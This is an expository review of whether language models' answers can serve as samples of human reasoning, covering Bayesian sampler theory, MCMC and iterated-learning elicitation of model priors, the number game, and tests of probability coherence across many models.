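People are usually more confident when they are right. According to the ABS, this is because errors are often slower. When errors are fast, the ABS can predict more confidence in errors than in correct answers. In the example of fast errors above, average confidence would be 74% for errors and 70% for correct answers. If people made fast errors on an easy, hurried task but were still less confident in them, that would contradict this explanation.

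People also repeat themselves too rarely for a sampler that rejects proposals, as Spicer and colleagues found with imagined gambles. Castillo and colleagues suggest that people leave out repeated samples. This can be tested, because an unreported sample still takes time. A sampler rejects most proposals when it is at a very likely outcome, so people should pause longest after typing the most likely outcomes. If they do not, the missing repeats are evidence against this type of sampler.

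## What a language model's output is a sample of

A sampler needs a distribution to draw from, and in most of the models so far a researcher wrote that distribution down by hand: a bell curve centred on 24 dots, for instance, or 256 combinations of eight diseases. Nobody can do this for open questions, such as why a friend is late or what a new tax will do to rents. A language model will give as many answers to such questions as anyone asks for, so its answers might stand in for the missing distribution. The argument for using them this way has three premises:

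1. People's errors arise because they draw only a few samples from a distribution over hypotheses.
2. A language model trained on human text approximates that distribution.
3. Drawing answers from the model resembles the way a mind draws them.

If all three premises are true, a few answers from a language model should show the same kinds of error as a person's judgment. The first premise has good evidence in some tasks, such as repeated judgments of probability, and much less in others. The third is doubtful as stated, because separate runs of a language model are independent, whereas people's successive samples seem to depend on one another and on where they started. But the third premise matters only if the second holds, because sampling the right way doesn't help if the distribution is wrong.

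### Reasoner, source of hypotheses or store of priors

How much of the argument a researcher needs depends on how they use the language model. The most demanding use is as the whole reasoner, where the model reads and answers the question and the researcher treats its answers like a participant's. This use needs all three premises. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (Banaji, 2026) tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in this role on two versions of a Bayesian reasoning task, with more than 5,000 trials. The models scored close to people, but their reasoning was more rigid and relied more on rules. Like people, but to a greater degree, they also condemned a hypothetical person for reasoning by Bayes' rule, even though they had done the same. Similar scores are therefore weak evidence of similar reasoning.

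A language model can instead generate hypotheses that a separate Bayesian model then weights, as in *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023) and *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026). The weighting can correct for hypotheses that the language model generates too often or too rarely, so the language model only has to produce the ones people would consider.

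A third possible use of a language model is to supply priors. The researcher then works out the rest with Bayes' rule and a sampling model. This use requires the second premise to hold for priors, but does not require the language model to draw its answers the way a mind does.

### From predicting words to Bayes' rule

It is not obvious why a program that predicts text should have anything like a posterior distribution. Suppose a bag holds equal numbers of two kinds of coin, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time. Someone picks a coin, tosses it a few times, writes the results on one line, and starts a new line with a new coin. A program trained on thousands of these lines learns to predict the next toss on a line from the earlier ones.

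After two heads, the best prediction is an 89% chance of a third. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability that the coin favours heads is 0.81/(0.81 + 0.01), or 98.8%, so the probability of a third head is 0.988 × 0.9 + 0.012 × 0.1, or 0.89. The program has no information about coins, but 89% of the lines that start with two heads continue with a third, so a program that predicts well must also give 89%.

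De Finetti's theorem makes this general. It applies to exchangeable sequences, which are equally probable in any order, like the tosses on one line. Any such sequence behaves as if someone had first picked a hidden cause θ at random and then drawn every item independently from it. The probability of the next item is therefore

P(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫ P(xₙ₊₁ | θ) × P(θ | x₁, …, xₙ) dθ

A language model learns to estimate the left side. The right side is a Bayesian prediction, averaged over the posterior distribution of the hidden cause. *Deep de Finetti* (Zhang, McCoy and colleagues, 2023) concludes that learning to predict the next word amounts to implicit Bayesian inference about whatever produced the text.

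The equation holds whenever the two numbers agree, however a program arrives at them. A program that stored a table of how often each opening led to heads would satisfy it without representing coins at all. That program would fail on any opening missing from the table. A real language model could fail in a similar way, because it often receives prompts unlike anything in its training data.

Text is also not exchangeable, since "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" describe different events. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and apply the theorem only to a document's topics, which depend little on word order. They trained small language models on artificial documents of 100 words, each a random mixture of five topics with the words in no particular order. They also trained a simple classifier to estimate the mixture from a model's internal activity. For a model that predicts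 each word from the earlier ones, the classifier identified the main topic in 83% of documents when one topic tended to dominate, and in 71% when the topics were more evenly mixed. A statistical topic model of the kind that generated the documents identified it in 87% and 80%.

Zhang and colleagues also found topic information in three models trained on natural text, including GPT-2 and Llama 2. These results fit the theory, but topics are an easy case, since even a plain table of word vectors, trained directly to predict the topics, reached 86% and 79% on the artificial documents. The experiments show that the information is present in the network, but they don't show that the network uses it to choose words. A document's topic is also very different from a set of hypotheses about why a friend is late.

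*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) argues more modestly that a Bayesian description can help researchers understand a system that only roughly approximates Bayesian inference. That is reasonable for many purposes, but modeling human errors requires more than a rough approximation, because the approximation adds its own errors, which may differ from the ones people make.

Gupta, Corona and colleagues, in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, looked for such errors by showing language models the results of biased coin tosses. The models broadly updated as Bayes' rule prescribes, and went wrong mainly because their priors were poorly calibrated. They also gave the tosses more weight than explicit statements about the coin's bias. This result is harder to reconcile with Bayes' rule, because a reasoner who trusts a statement of the exact bias learns nothing about the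 bias from the tosses.

### Text records answers, not hypotheses

Even a perfect predictor of human text might not supply the distribution that the second premise requires. People mostly write down the answers they settle on, and if the first premise is true, small samples have already affected those answers.

In the earlier example, drivers give the bridge a probability of 0.7 and follow the majority of three samples, so 78% of them choose it. A language model that learns from their written choices will answer "bridge" 78% of the time, not 70%, so one draw from the model is enough to imitate a driver. A researcher who takes the majority of three draws, to imitate a mind that takes three samples, will get "bridge" 88% of the time, because the drivers' choices already reflect a majority of three samples. The right number of draws therefore depends on whether the model has learned people's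 hypotheses or their conclusions, and most text contains some of each.

Training text also comes from many writers, so ten draws from a model may resemble ten people's answers more than ten ideas from one person. A prompt that describes a particular person might make the draws more like that person's ideas, but it would have to convey what the person knows.

Companies then train most language models further, to follow instructions and give answers that users like. This changes the distribution again. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), for example, attributes some of models' habits in picking numbers to this training. After such training, even a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, no longer gives the distribution learned from human text.

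### A Markov chain with a language model inside

One way to find out what distribution a language model has learned is to make it part of a sampler. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024), in *Recovering Mental Representations from Large Language Models with Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, did this with GPT-4 and the colours of six objects. Each colour was a code of three numbers, for hue, saturation and lightness. Their procedure, which psychologists had first used with people, works as follows for a lemon:

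1. Start with an arbitrary colour.
2. Propose another one. Nine times out of ten it is close to the current colour, and otherwise it can be any colour at all.
3. Ask GPT-4 which of the two better matches a lemon.
4. Keep the colour it chooses, and return to step 2.

In the long run, the colours follow the model's own distribution p, provided that the model chooses the new colour x′ over the current colour x with probability

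p(x′) / [p(x′) + p(x)]

When one colour is three times as probable as the other, GPT-4 must choose it three times out of four. If GPT-4 always chose the better match, the chain would move to the most lemon-like colour and stay there, and the researchers would mistake GPT-4's top choice for a narrow distribution.

They compared this method with three others by measuring the Hellinger distance between each set of colours and the colours that people had produced in an earlier experiment. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. The last column averages their results over the six objects.

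| Method | What GPT-4 does | Average distance from people |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | Names a colour for the object | 0.96 |
| Direct sampling | Says whether a random colour matches the object | 0.96 |
| MCMC | Chooses between the current colour and a new one | 0.91 |
| Gibbs sampling | Fills in one missing number of the colour code | 0.95 |

MCMC did best overall, but its average of 0.91 is still close to no overlap, and for grass the distance was 0.98. It also brought GPT-4's most probable colour for a lemon much closer to people's, from a distance of 13.5 with direct prompting to 3.2.

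Some of that distance comes from the measurement. The researchers divided the colours into 1,800 cells and compared runs of only 500 samples, so even two runs with the same mind would not have matched exactly. The human colours also came from a procedure that averaged five people's answers at each step. If the answers are independent, their average has a fifth of the variance of a single person's answer, so the human distribution was probably narrower than any individual's. The experiment shows that the distribution recovered from a language model depends on how the model is questioned, but it gives little reason to treat GPT-4's colours as samples from a human mind.

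### Reading priors from a chain of predictions

Lewandowsky and colleagues had recovered people's priors by using each prediction to generate the next question. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, replaced the participants with GPT-4. For example, they asked it how long a man of a certain age would live, then drew the next age at random between 1 and GPT-4's answer. As with people, the distribution of predictions will converge to GPT-4's prior if it answers by sampling from its posterior. Zhu and Griffiths ran 100 such chains of 12 steps for each question.

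The comparison covered six everyday quantities from the human study. GPT-4's most common predictions matched people's on all six, though the overall shapes of the distributions sometimes differed. The comparison was by eye, because the human data existed only as published graphs. The largest difference was in predictions of how long pharaohs reigned, which people overestimate, apparently because they think of modern lifespans. GPT-4 gave more accurate answers, but a substitute for human reasoning should have reproduced the error.

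Zhu and Griffiths also elicited GPT-4's prior expectations about causes by asking how often a protein switches a gene on or off. They then checked whether these expectations helped predict GPT-4's answers to new questions of the same kind. For proteins that switch genes on, predictions based on the elicited prior had a correlation of 0.86 with the answers, but a flat prior, which treats all causal strengths as equally likely, did almost as well, at 0.85. For proteins that switch genes off, the elicited prior had the higher correlation (0.79 against 0.72) but a slightly larger typical error. So the elicited prior contains some information about GPT-4, but its predictions were not much better than those of a flat prior.

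They propose using a language model's priors as surrogates for human ones, at least as a starting hypothesis that experiments with people can test. They also applied the method to events for which nobody has measured human priors this way, such as the arrival of superhuman AI, for which GPT-4's median was 2042. The method is a sensible source of hypotheses, but it cannot replace the experiments. Where people make errors and the model is more accurate, as with the reigns of pharaohs, the model's priors differ from human ones, and nothing in its output identifies these cases.

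### How a fixed rule can look like a prior

The method assumes that the language model samples its answers. In one task, GPT-4 was told how many of 10 coin tosses had come up heads and predicted the number of heads in another 100. The computer then used that prediction to generate the next 10 tosses. Over repeated rounds, the predictions drifted towards 0 or 100 heads, as if GPT-4's answers reflected the implausible assumption that almost every coin lands the same way each time.

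Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, found a simpler explanation. Suppose the model has no prior and only scales up its input, so that 7 heads out of 10 become 70 out of 100. The next 10 tosses then contain 7 heads on average, but there might be 8 by chance, and the model would then predict 80. The number wanders until it reaches 0 or 10. It then stays there, because a model given 10 heads predicts 100, and a coin that always lands heads produces 10 more.

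Each step leaves the average number of heads unchanged, so a chain that starts at 7 heads ends at 10 with probability 0.7 and at 0 with probability 0.3. Zhu and Griffiths started their chains from coins with a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of heads. If these three starting points were equally common, the final answers would split evenly between 0 and 10 and look like a symmetrical U-shaped prior, although the model had no such prior.

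Cui and Yu therefore suggest starting the chains from different values. A chain that samples from a posterior should settle into the same distribution wherever it starts, but if a model only scales up, its final distribution will depend on the starting value. They tested six models from 2024 at a temperature of 1. GPT-4o mini behaved as the scaling rule predicts. GPT-4o ended at all heads from every starting value, because it avoided predicting zero heads and so could get stuck only at the other extreme. Two Claude models settled into a bell-shaped curve around one half, and Llama 3.1 settled into a curve that favoured low numbers of heads. On lifespans, all six models passed the test.

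However, a model can pass without sampling. For example, a model could start with a flat prior, under which every bias is equally likely, update it on the 10 tosses, and always report the average of its posterior. After S heads it would predict a proportion of (S + 1)/12. Its chains would never get stuck and would settle into the same distribution wherever they started. But that distribution clusters around one half, with a standard deviation of 0.22, while the flat prior has a standard deviation of 0.29. A researcher would wrongly conclude that the model's prior favors fairly even coins. The bell-shaped curves of the Claude models could have arisen this way. On lifespans, a model that always gave the same prediction for the same age could also pass, because the computer's random choice of ages would supply the variation.

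A more direct check is to repeat one prompt many times and compare the spread of the answers with the spread that the supposed posterior implies. The same caution applies to people, who also produced U-shaped results in this kind of experiment, although for people the probability phrases in British texts separately suggest a U-shaped prior.

### The number game

Tasks involving coins and lifespans test how well a language model handles a single quantity. In the number game, a standard task for studying how people infer concepts, the hypotheses are rules instead. Participants see a few numbers between 1 and 100 that fit a hidden rule, then judge which other numbers fit it. After seeing 16, someone might accept 17 because it is close to 16, or 32 because both are powers of two.

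Bazigaran and Sohn, in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, used a Bayesian model of the game to compare the two. The model's hypotheses include mathematical rules, such as even numbers or primes, and every possible interval, such as 20 to 30. If someone picks the examples at random from the numbers that fit the rule, a rule that covers |h| numbers gives each example a probability of 1/|h|. The likelihood of n examples is then (1/|h|)ⁿ, so each example that fits both a narrow rule and a broad one shifts probability toward the narrow one. Psychologists call this the size principle. The example below uses three hypotheses and invented priors.

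| Hypothesis | Numbers it covers | Prior | After 16 | After 16 and 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even numbers | 50 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| Powers of two (2 to 64) | 6 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| Numbers from 10 to 20 | 11 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0 |

To judge a new number, the Bayesian model adds up the posterior probabilities of the hypotheses that include it. When 16 is the only example, the probability is 0.49 for 17 and 0.70 for 18. Adding 8 as a second example shifts the judgment from closeness to a rule, with 17 now impossible and 18 down to 0.08.

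The size principle depends on how the examples were chosen. *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* (2026) contrasts the number game with tasks in which the hidden rule determines only an item's label, not which item appears. If somebody had chosen 16 and 8 without regard to the rule and then learned that both fit it, every rule that includes them would explain the labels equally well. In the example, "even numbers" would keep a probability of 0.86. When a language model's answers differ from people's, they may therefore reflect a different assumption about how the examples were chosen. The model may also lack the relevant rule, and *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences* (2025) separately measured models' knowledge of each rule, in the number game and in a similar game with cities.

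Bazigaran and Sohn found that the Bayesian model matched people better than the language models did. People moved flexibly between rules and closeness, while the language models relied more on mathematical rules. The language models also needed more examples to generalise than people, who needed only one. This matters for the second premise because a distribution that leaves out hypotheses based on closeness cannot reproduce judgments that depend on them, however many samples one draws.

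Some of the difference remains in newer models. *CogGym* (2026), a collection of psychological experiments for comparing people with machines, includes a number-game question among the cases where Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 departed from a clear human consensus. *CogGym* selected these cases because the disagreement was large, so they show that such gaps remain but not how common they are.

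The game can also test whether a language model has a single posterior. A researcher can ask the model to state the rule, to rate how probable a given rule is, or to predict whether a new number fits. For a Bayesian reasoner who answers by sampling, the three answers must agree. After 16, the reasoner in the table would name "powers of two" 30% of the time, rate it at 30%, and give 18 a probability of 70%. Suppose a language model names "powers of two" in 90% of runs but still gives 18 a probability of 70%. Since 18 is not a power of two, its probability should be at most 10%, so no single distribution could produce both answers.

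*Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models* (Mondal et al., 2026) reports evidence of such a split outside the number game. It compared models' answers to explicit questions about probability with the probabilities implied by how they continued a text. The implied probabilities were often far from the correct values, for example because earlier independent events influenced them, and multiple-choice questions did not reveal these errors. Sampling a model's continuations and asking it for a number may therefore measure two different distributions.

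Generating hypotheses raises a further difficulty, because Bayes' rule can only reweigh hypotheses already on the list. In *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), a language model plays 20 Questions by listing up to 50 animals, removing those that the answers exclude and adding new candidates as the game goes on. Under strict Bayesian updating, an animal missing from the first list would stay at probability zero, so the list could only shrink. People also think of new possibilities halfway through a problem. A model of their reasoning has to allow for this, but then the hypotheses that come up later are no longer samples from the posterior the reasoner began with.

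## Probability judgments by language models

When a language model states a probability, researchers can check it against the same identities they use on people. Zhu and Griffiths (2024) ran an early test in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*. They asked four models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2) about 24 pairs of possible events in 2025. Half of the pairs concerned English weather, such as "rainy" and "cold", and half politics and society, such as Britain or Greece having left the EU. The models judged each event alone and in combination with the other. They had to reply with only a number, so they could not reason in writing first. Zhu and Griffiths used temperatures of 0 and 1, and asked every question five times at temperature 1.

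All four models deviated from the identities in the way people do. The more the added judgments in a combination outnumbered the subtracted ones, the further its average rose above zero. Repeated answers also showed the inverted-U curve, varying most when their average was near one half. Within each family, the larger model's answers were more coherent, varied less and leaned less towards one half, but no model was fully coherent.

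### Does a similar curve mean a similar mechanism?

Zhu and Griffiths trace these patterns to how language models learn. If predicting the next word amounts to inferring a hidden cause of the text, the hidden cause of an answer about Greece could be the underlying probability that Greece will leave. The model's answer would then summarise a posterior over that probability, as the Bayesian sampler's answer does. They acknowledge that the answers do not qualitatively distinguish the Bayesian sampler from PT+N, but they prefer the Bayesian sampler because of this argument about training.

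The identities are a weak test of the idea, because anything that pulls answers towards 50% will produce some of the human pattern. Zhu and Griffiths point out that a program that answered 50% to every question would show the pattern in an extreme form, scoring 0, 0.5 and 1 on the three kinds of combination.

The inverted U is not much stronger evidence. In the Bayesian sampler, answers vary because each judgment uses new samples of the event. A language model receives the same prompt every time, so its posterior stays the same. Its answers vary only because the program picks tokens at random, but this randomness is enough to produce an inverted U. For example, if the model's probabilities for its possible answers follow a beta distribution with mean m and parameters that add up to 9, the variance of its answers is m(1 − m)/10. A researcher who applied Sundh and colleagues' method would conclude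 that the model takes ten samples per judgment, although it has not counted any. The intercept of the fitted line could help distinguish the theories, but five answers per question give a poor estimate of the variance, typically off by about 70% if the answers are normally distributed.

The models may also have learned the errors from human text. In the discussion of *ChatGPT challenges the case for human irrationality*, a LessWrong post, one reader objected that such tests measure the biases of the training data rather than the model's. The reply defended a narrower conclusion, that a conjunction fallacy is poor evidence of an underlying probabilistic process. The same is true of people, which is one reason researchers who study people also look at variances and response times.

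A model of human reasoning fitted to a language model's choices can also stop fitting when the wording changes. *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025) replaced the numerical probabilities in gambles with verbal equivalents. This could change both a language model's choices and the parameters fitted to them, even when the original fit was acceptable.

### The law of total probability

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven much newer models and varied the wording deliberately. In one problem, several sources report on whether a textile plant will close. Each source is either careful or careless, and some have a track record that hints at which. In separate conversations, the model estimates how likely the plant is to close, how likely it is that one of the sources, a newspaper, is careful, and how likely the plant is to close in either case. The correct answers are 0.307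 for closure, 0.258 for a careful newspaper, and 0.114 and 0.374 for closure if the newspaper is careful or careless. The law of total probability connects them:

0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

A model can pass this test even if its probabilities are wrong, as long as its direct answer equals the total that its other answers imply. Potash measured the gap between the two in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), a scale on which a move from 1% to 2% is about as large as a move from 33% to 50%. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

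| Model | Average gap | Noise from rewording | Persistent gap | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 1,100 |

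GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from their own decompositions by only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points on average. Every model had a gap close to zero on the simpler problems that stated all the probabilities. The gaps were largest when the event required several linked claims to be true and the prompt described the sources only in words. On those problems, the average gap was 0.80 for Haiku, 0.64 for Gemini and 0.16 for GPT-6.1 Sol.

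Potash asked a subset of the questions in three wordings to find out how much of each gap was noise. The wordings began "What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that". Gaps of +0.3, 0 and −0.3 for one problem would mean that the model's answers are unstable but show no consistent contradiction, whereas gaps of +0.4, +0.5 and +0.6 would mean that the contradiction appears in all three wordings.

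In general, each gap is a persistent part μ, which belongs to the problem, plus noise with variance σ², which changes with the wording. The spread of the three gaps around their own average gives σ². That average still contains some noise, with a variance of σ²/3, so Potash squares it, subtracts σ²/3 and averages the result over all the problems to estimate μ². Someone who averages the gap over K wordings can expect a squared gap of

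μ² + σ²/K

More wordings shrink only the second term. With one wording, Gemini and GLM have almost the same typical gap, 0.57 and 0.54. With ten, Gemini's falls to 0.32 and GLM's to 0.20, and with an unlimited number they would end at 0.28 and 0.11. The crowd within has the same limit. (These estimates come from only 57 problems, and GLM's persistent gap could be anywhere from 0 to 0.25.)

The persistent gaps differed from problem to problem, so no fixed correction would remove them. Haiku's and DeepSeek's direct answers tended to be too high relative to their other answers, while Gemini's tended to be too low. On the problems with linked claims, the high answers would be consistent with overestimating conjunctions.

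The Bayesian sampler also predicts gaps that differ from problem to problem. If every judgment is pulled towards one half with strength d, the direct answer should exceed the decomposition by

d(1 − 2d) × (a − a′) × (2z − 1)

where z is the probability that the newspaper is careful, and a and a′ are the probabilities of closure if it is careful or careless. For the textile plant and d = 0.05, one of Sundh and colleagues' estimates for people, this is 0.6 percentage points. It would be less than 4 points for any problem of this type in the test, whereas Gemini's persistent gap corresponds to about 7 points near 50%. A correction of human size is therefore too weak to explain the incoherence of the less coherent models. The formula also predicts the sign of each gap, which researchers could check in Potash's data.

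### More reasoning, or any reasoning

The two most coherent models used the fewest reasoning tokens. When Potash compared the three wordings of the same question, the wording that prompted more reasoning produced answers no more coherent than the others did. If reasoning tokens worked like samples, longer reasoning should have made the models more coherent.

Whether a model reasons in writing at all seems to matter more. *From Prompts to Posteriors* reports that models generally violate Bayes' rule when they answer without reasoning, while modern reasoning models compute the exact posterior when the problem supplies the prior and the likelihoods. Some of the progress since the 2024 test may come from letting models calculate, which that test did not allow. Calculating makes the newer models better at probability but worse candidates for a sampling theory of the mind, which assumes that people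 do not calculate.

Without reasoning, a model can be incoherent in ways that do not resemble people. People's judgments of the probability of an event and its opposite add up to about 1 on average. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) asked Qwen3.8-27B whether a label applied to a text and, separately, whether it did not. The two probabilities of "yes" in the model's next-token distribution added up to 0.74 on average, and in 196 of 480 pairs the model rejected both statements. When the model wrote out its probabilities, they added up to 1.05. So the direction of the error depended on how the researchers read the probability. The next-token distribution, which seems closer to the model's underlying beliefs, gave the less human result.

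### GPT-5 and 553 voters

*Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) compares GPT-5's probability judgments with people's. The human answers came from a study by Huang and co-workers, who asked Americans shortly before the 2020 election how likely Joe Biden or Donald Trump was to win particular states and combinations of states. Imannezhad and colleagues put the same 78 questions to GPT-5 in 553 sessions, each of which began with the age, gender, education and home state of one participant. They asked the model for first impressions and let it see only its last seven questions and answers, as a rough imitation of human working memory.

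| | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunctions rated above at least one of their parts | 58.5% | 18.8% |
| Share of those violations in which the conjunction exceeds both parts | 37.0% | 0.5% |
| Disjunctions rated below at least one of their parts | 57.5% | 18.7% |
| Average distance from 1 of a state's two win probabilities added together | 0.248 | 0.00004 |

The percentages include violations as small as a single point, and most of GPT-5's violations were small. In the last row, people's 0.248 does not mean that their answers were biased in one direction, because random error alone increases an average distance. GPT-5 also had an advantage, because the six questions about single states came first and its memory held seven answers. When it judged Biden's chances in Ohio, it could still see any figure it had already given for Trump there and subtract that from 100.

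GPT-5 might have avoided errors because its training data included the result of the 2020 election. To test this, Imannezhad and colleagues repeated the task for the 2028 election with unnamed candidates and 100 of the personas. The rate of conjunction errors fell further, to 12.9%, so hindsight does not explain the low rates.

They conclude that GPT-5's judgments differ from people's in more ways than being less noisy. Its rates of conjunction and disjunction errors correlated at 0.97 across sessions, compared with 0.03 across people. This reminded them of an early quantum model of judgment, in which considering one event changes a person's mental state before they consider the next. That model allows a conjunction to be judged more probable than one of its parts, but never both. They add that the correlation may be a side effect of GPT-5's very low error rates. It may also reflect the questions,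 because each session covered one of two sets of three states. The set strongly affected both error rates, while the personas had no robust effect. If both rates were higher for the same set, this alone would produce some correlation.

The near-absence of double errors also has a simpler explanation. GPT-5's average probability that Trump would win was about 91% in Missouri and 68% in Ohio. If he won Ohio, he would almost certainly win Missouri, so the probability of winning both should be just under 68%. An answer of 69% would break the rule for Ohio, but only an answer above 91% would break it for both states. A reasoner with small errors would hardly ever give such an answer, whatever its mechanism.

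The human data do not clearly favour the Bayesian sampler either. Huang and co-workers found that a newer quantum model, which also draws samples, predicted people's answers better. For each pair of states, the probabilities of the four possible combinations of winners should add up to 1, but people's totals differed from 1 by 1.25 on average. Someone who answered 50% every time would be off by only 1, so a pull towards one half probably does not fully explain the errors.

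### Anchors, base rates and conjunctions

Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested models for several classic errors using mostly new material, which makes it less likely that a model had seen the answers. To test anchoring, Jhang included in the prompt a number 1.5 times too high or too low and attributed it to a random-number generator. The index in the table is 1 if the estimates moved as far as the anchors and 0 if they did not move. To test judgments of conjunctions, Jhang wrote 20 character sketches. In one, Tomasz spends his weekends hiking with a camera and a field guide to birds, and the model judges how likely he is to drive a lorry for a living and how likely he is to both drive a lorry and belong to a birdwatching club. The last column gives the average probability of the conjunction minus that of its less likely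 part, which cannot be positive for a coherent judge.

| Model | Pull of a random anchor | Conjunction minus its less likely part |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.03 | −1.4 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.02 | −1.5 points |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | 0.03 | −1.1 points |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | 0.04 | +0.1 points |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.04 | +9.6 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.95 | +13.0 points |

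The two open-weight models at the bottom clearly committed the conjunction fallacy on average, while the others did not. The anchoring results are firm for the first four rows and very uncertain for the last two. When the prompt attributed the same numbers to a reliable source, the index rose by 0.46 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.47 for Sonnet. These models therefore used the number as evidence when the prompt gave them a reason to, and otherwise ignored it. A sampler that starts from the number it has just seen would also follow a random anchor, as people did with Tversky and Kahneman's wheel of fortune.

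None of the six setups showed base-rate neglect when the problem listed its numbers plainly, and their answers changed with the base rate almost exactly as Bayes' rule requires. In a later test, Jhang put the numbers into a story. When models with reasoning switched off gave a single estimate, they were off by an average of 16 points (GPT-4o mini) and 26 points (Qwen3-8B), while gpt-oss-120b, which reasons, was off by less than a tenth of a point. On the usual percentage scale, 44% of Qwen3-8B's answers to these stories matched one of the percentages in the text.

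A model that judges probabilities coherently in new problems may not do so in famous ones. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) gave the Linda problem to people and to six models standing in for individual people. The average ratings of "feminist bank teller" and "bank teller" differed by 0.95 for people and by between 0.49 and 2.70 for the models, always in the same direction. Four of the six models showed a larger effect than people. But the models anchored much less than people did. On one question, a higher anchor raised people's average estimate from 166 to 839, while the largest increase for any model was from 341 to 423. A single limit on the number of samples would not strengthen one effect and weaken the other.

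The wording of a problem can completely determine whether a model answers correctly. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, on two versions of a task about a person's occupation and membership of an activist group. Jev chose the correct statement in all 500 runs of the original version and in none of the 500 runs of an edited one. Someone who judges probabilities from a few samples should sometimes get such a problem wrong, at a rate that depends on the probabilities involved. A change from 0% to 100% errors looks more like a learned response to particular words than like sampling.

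### Several estimates in one reply

People's estimates become more accurate when they average two of their own guesses, and averaging might also help a language model that gives several estimates at once. Jhang asked for five weighted estimates in a single reply. For Tomasz the lorry-driving birdwatcher, GPT-6.1 Sol listed 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, with a weighted average of 1.9%. Its direct answer in a separate conversation was 2%, so the list looks like a range around one answer. On the base-rate problems, the model gave the same number five times in all 240 replies.

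The request often made the estimates worse. In a follow-up experiment with four models, including Qwen3-8B, the average error on Bayesian problems was 5.1 points for a single estimate, 7.8 for several estimates and 10.5 for several estimates with weights. A request to work through the arithmetic reduced the error to 0.8. Asking for weights added 2.75 points, but when Jhang applied the weights to the same list instead of taking a plain average, the error changed by only 0.05 points. Most of the added error therefore arose when the model wrote the list. A researcher who wants the equivalent of a person's repeated judgments should use separate conversations.

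Separate conversations also preserve more of the incoherence. Four of the six original setups gave conjunctions relatively lower probabilities, by 2.3 to 3.4 points, when they judged all the statements about a person in one reply. In that format, the parts were visible next to the conjunction, but Jhang notes that the two formats also differ in other ways.

### What falling incoherence means for models of people

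As language models become more coherent, they become less suitable as direct stand-ins for people whose judgments are incoherent. The problem extends beyond explicit probabilities to everyday causal reasoning, on which *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compared 142 people with 46 models. The strong models DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 outperformed the participants, but their answers agreed less with the human ones. Telling a strong model to act like a particular person does not solve this problem, since GPT-5 stayed far more coherent than the voters whose profiles it received.

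A weaker model, or a strong one with its reasoning switched off, will make more errors, but they may not be the errors people make. Qwen3.8-27B's tendency to reject both a statement and its negation would raise the error rate of a simulated population without making its answers more human. Before using such a model, a researcher would have to show that it reproduces the size and direction of human errors on each type of question, which would require already having the human data.

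Coherence is an advantage if the language model supplies only the underlying probabilities and a separate sampling model adds the human limits. The Bayesian sampler assumes that the underlying probabilities are coherent. With d = 0.08, it turns an underlying probability of 10% into an average judgment of 16%. If the language model already had the same bias, it would give 16% instead of 10%, and the sampling model would raise this to 22%, counting the human error twice. A strong language model mostly avoids this problem, but its probabilities may reflect much more information than the people being modeled have, so researchers still have to check that those people would start from the same 10%.

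## Language models as a source of hypotheses in models of people

The original Bayesian model of the number game included more than 5,000 rules, far more than a person could consider. A language model given the same examples as a person can instead propose a few dozen rules, which a separate Bayesian step then weighs. If the combined model makes the same mistakes as people, the cause could be which rules the language model proposed, how few it proposed, the prior, or noise that the researchers added.

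### Rules in plain language

In *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language*, Kevin Ellis tested a model of this kind on the number game. If the examples are 16, 8, 2 and 64, it works as follows:

1. A language model completes the phrase "The number is" perhaps 100 times, which gives rules such as "a power of two" or "even".
2. A language model translates each rule into a short program, and the computer runs the program on every number from 1 to 100 to see which ones fit.
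3. Each distinct rule gets a weight, which is its prior multiplied by the likelihood of every example. An example that fits a rule covering |C| numbers has a likelihood of (1 − ε)/|C| + ε/100, and one that doesn't fit has a likelihood of ε/100.
4. The probability that a new number belongs with the examples is the share of the total weight that goes to rules covering it.

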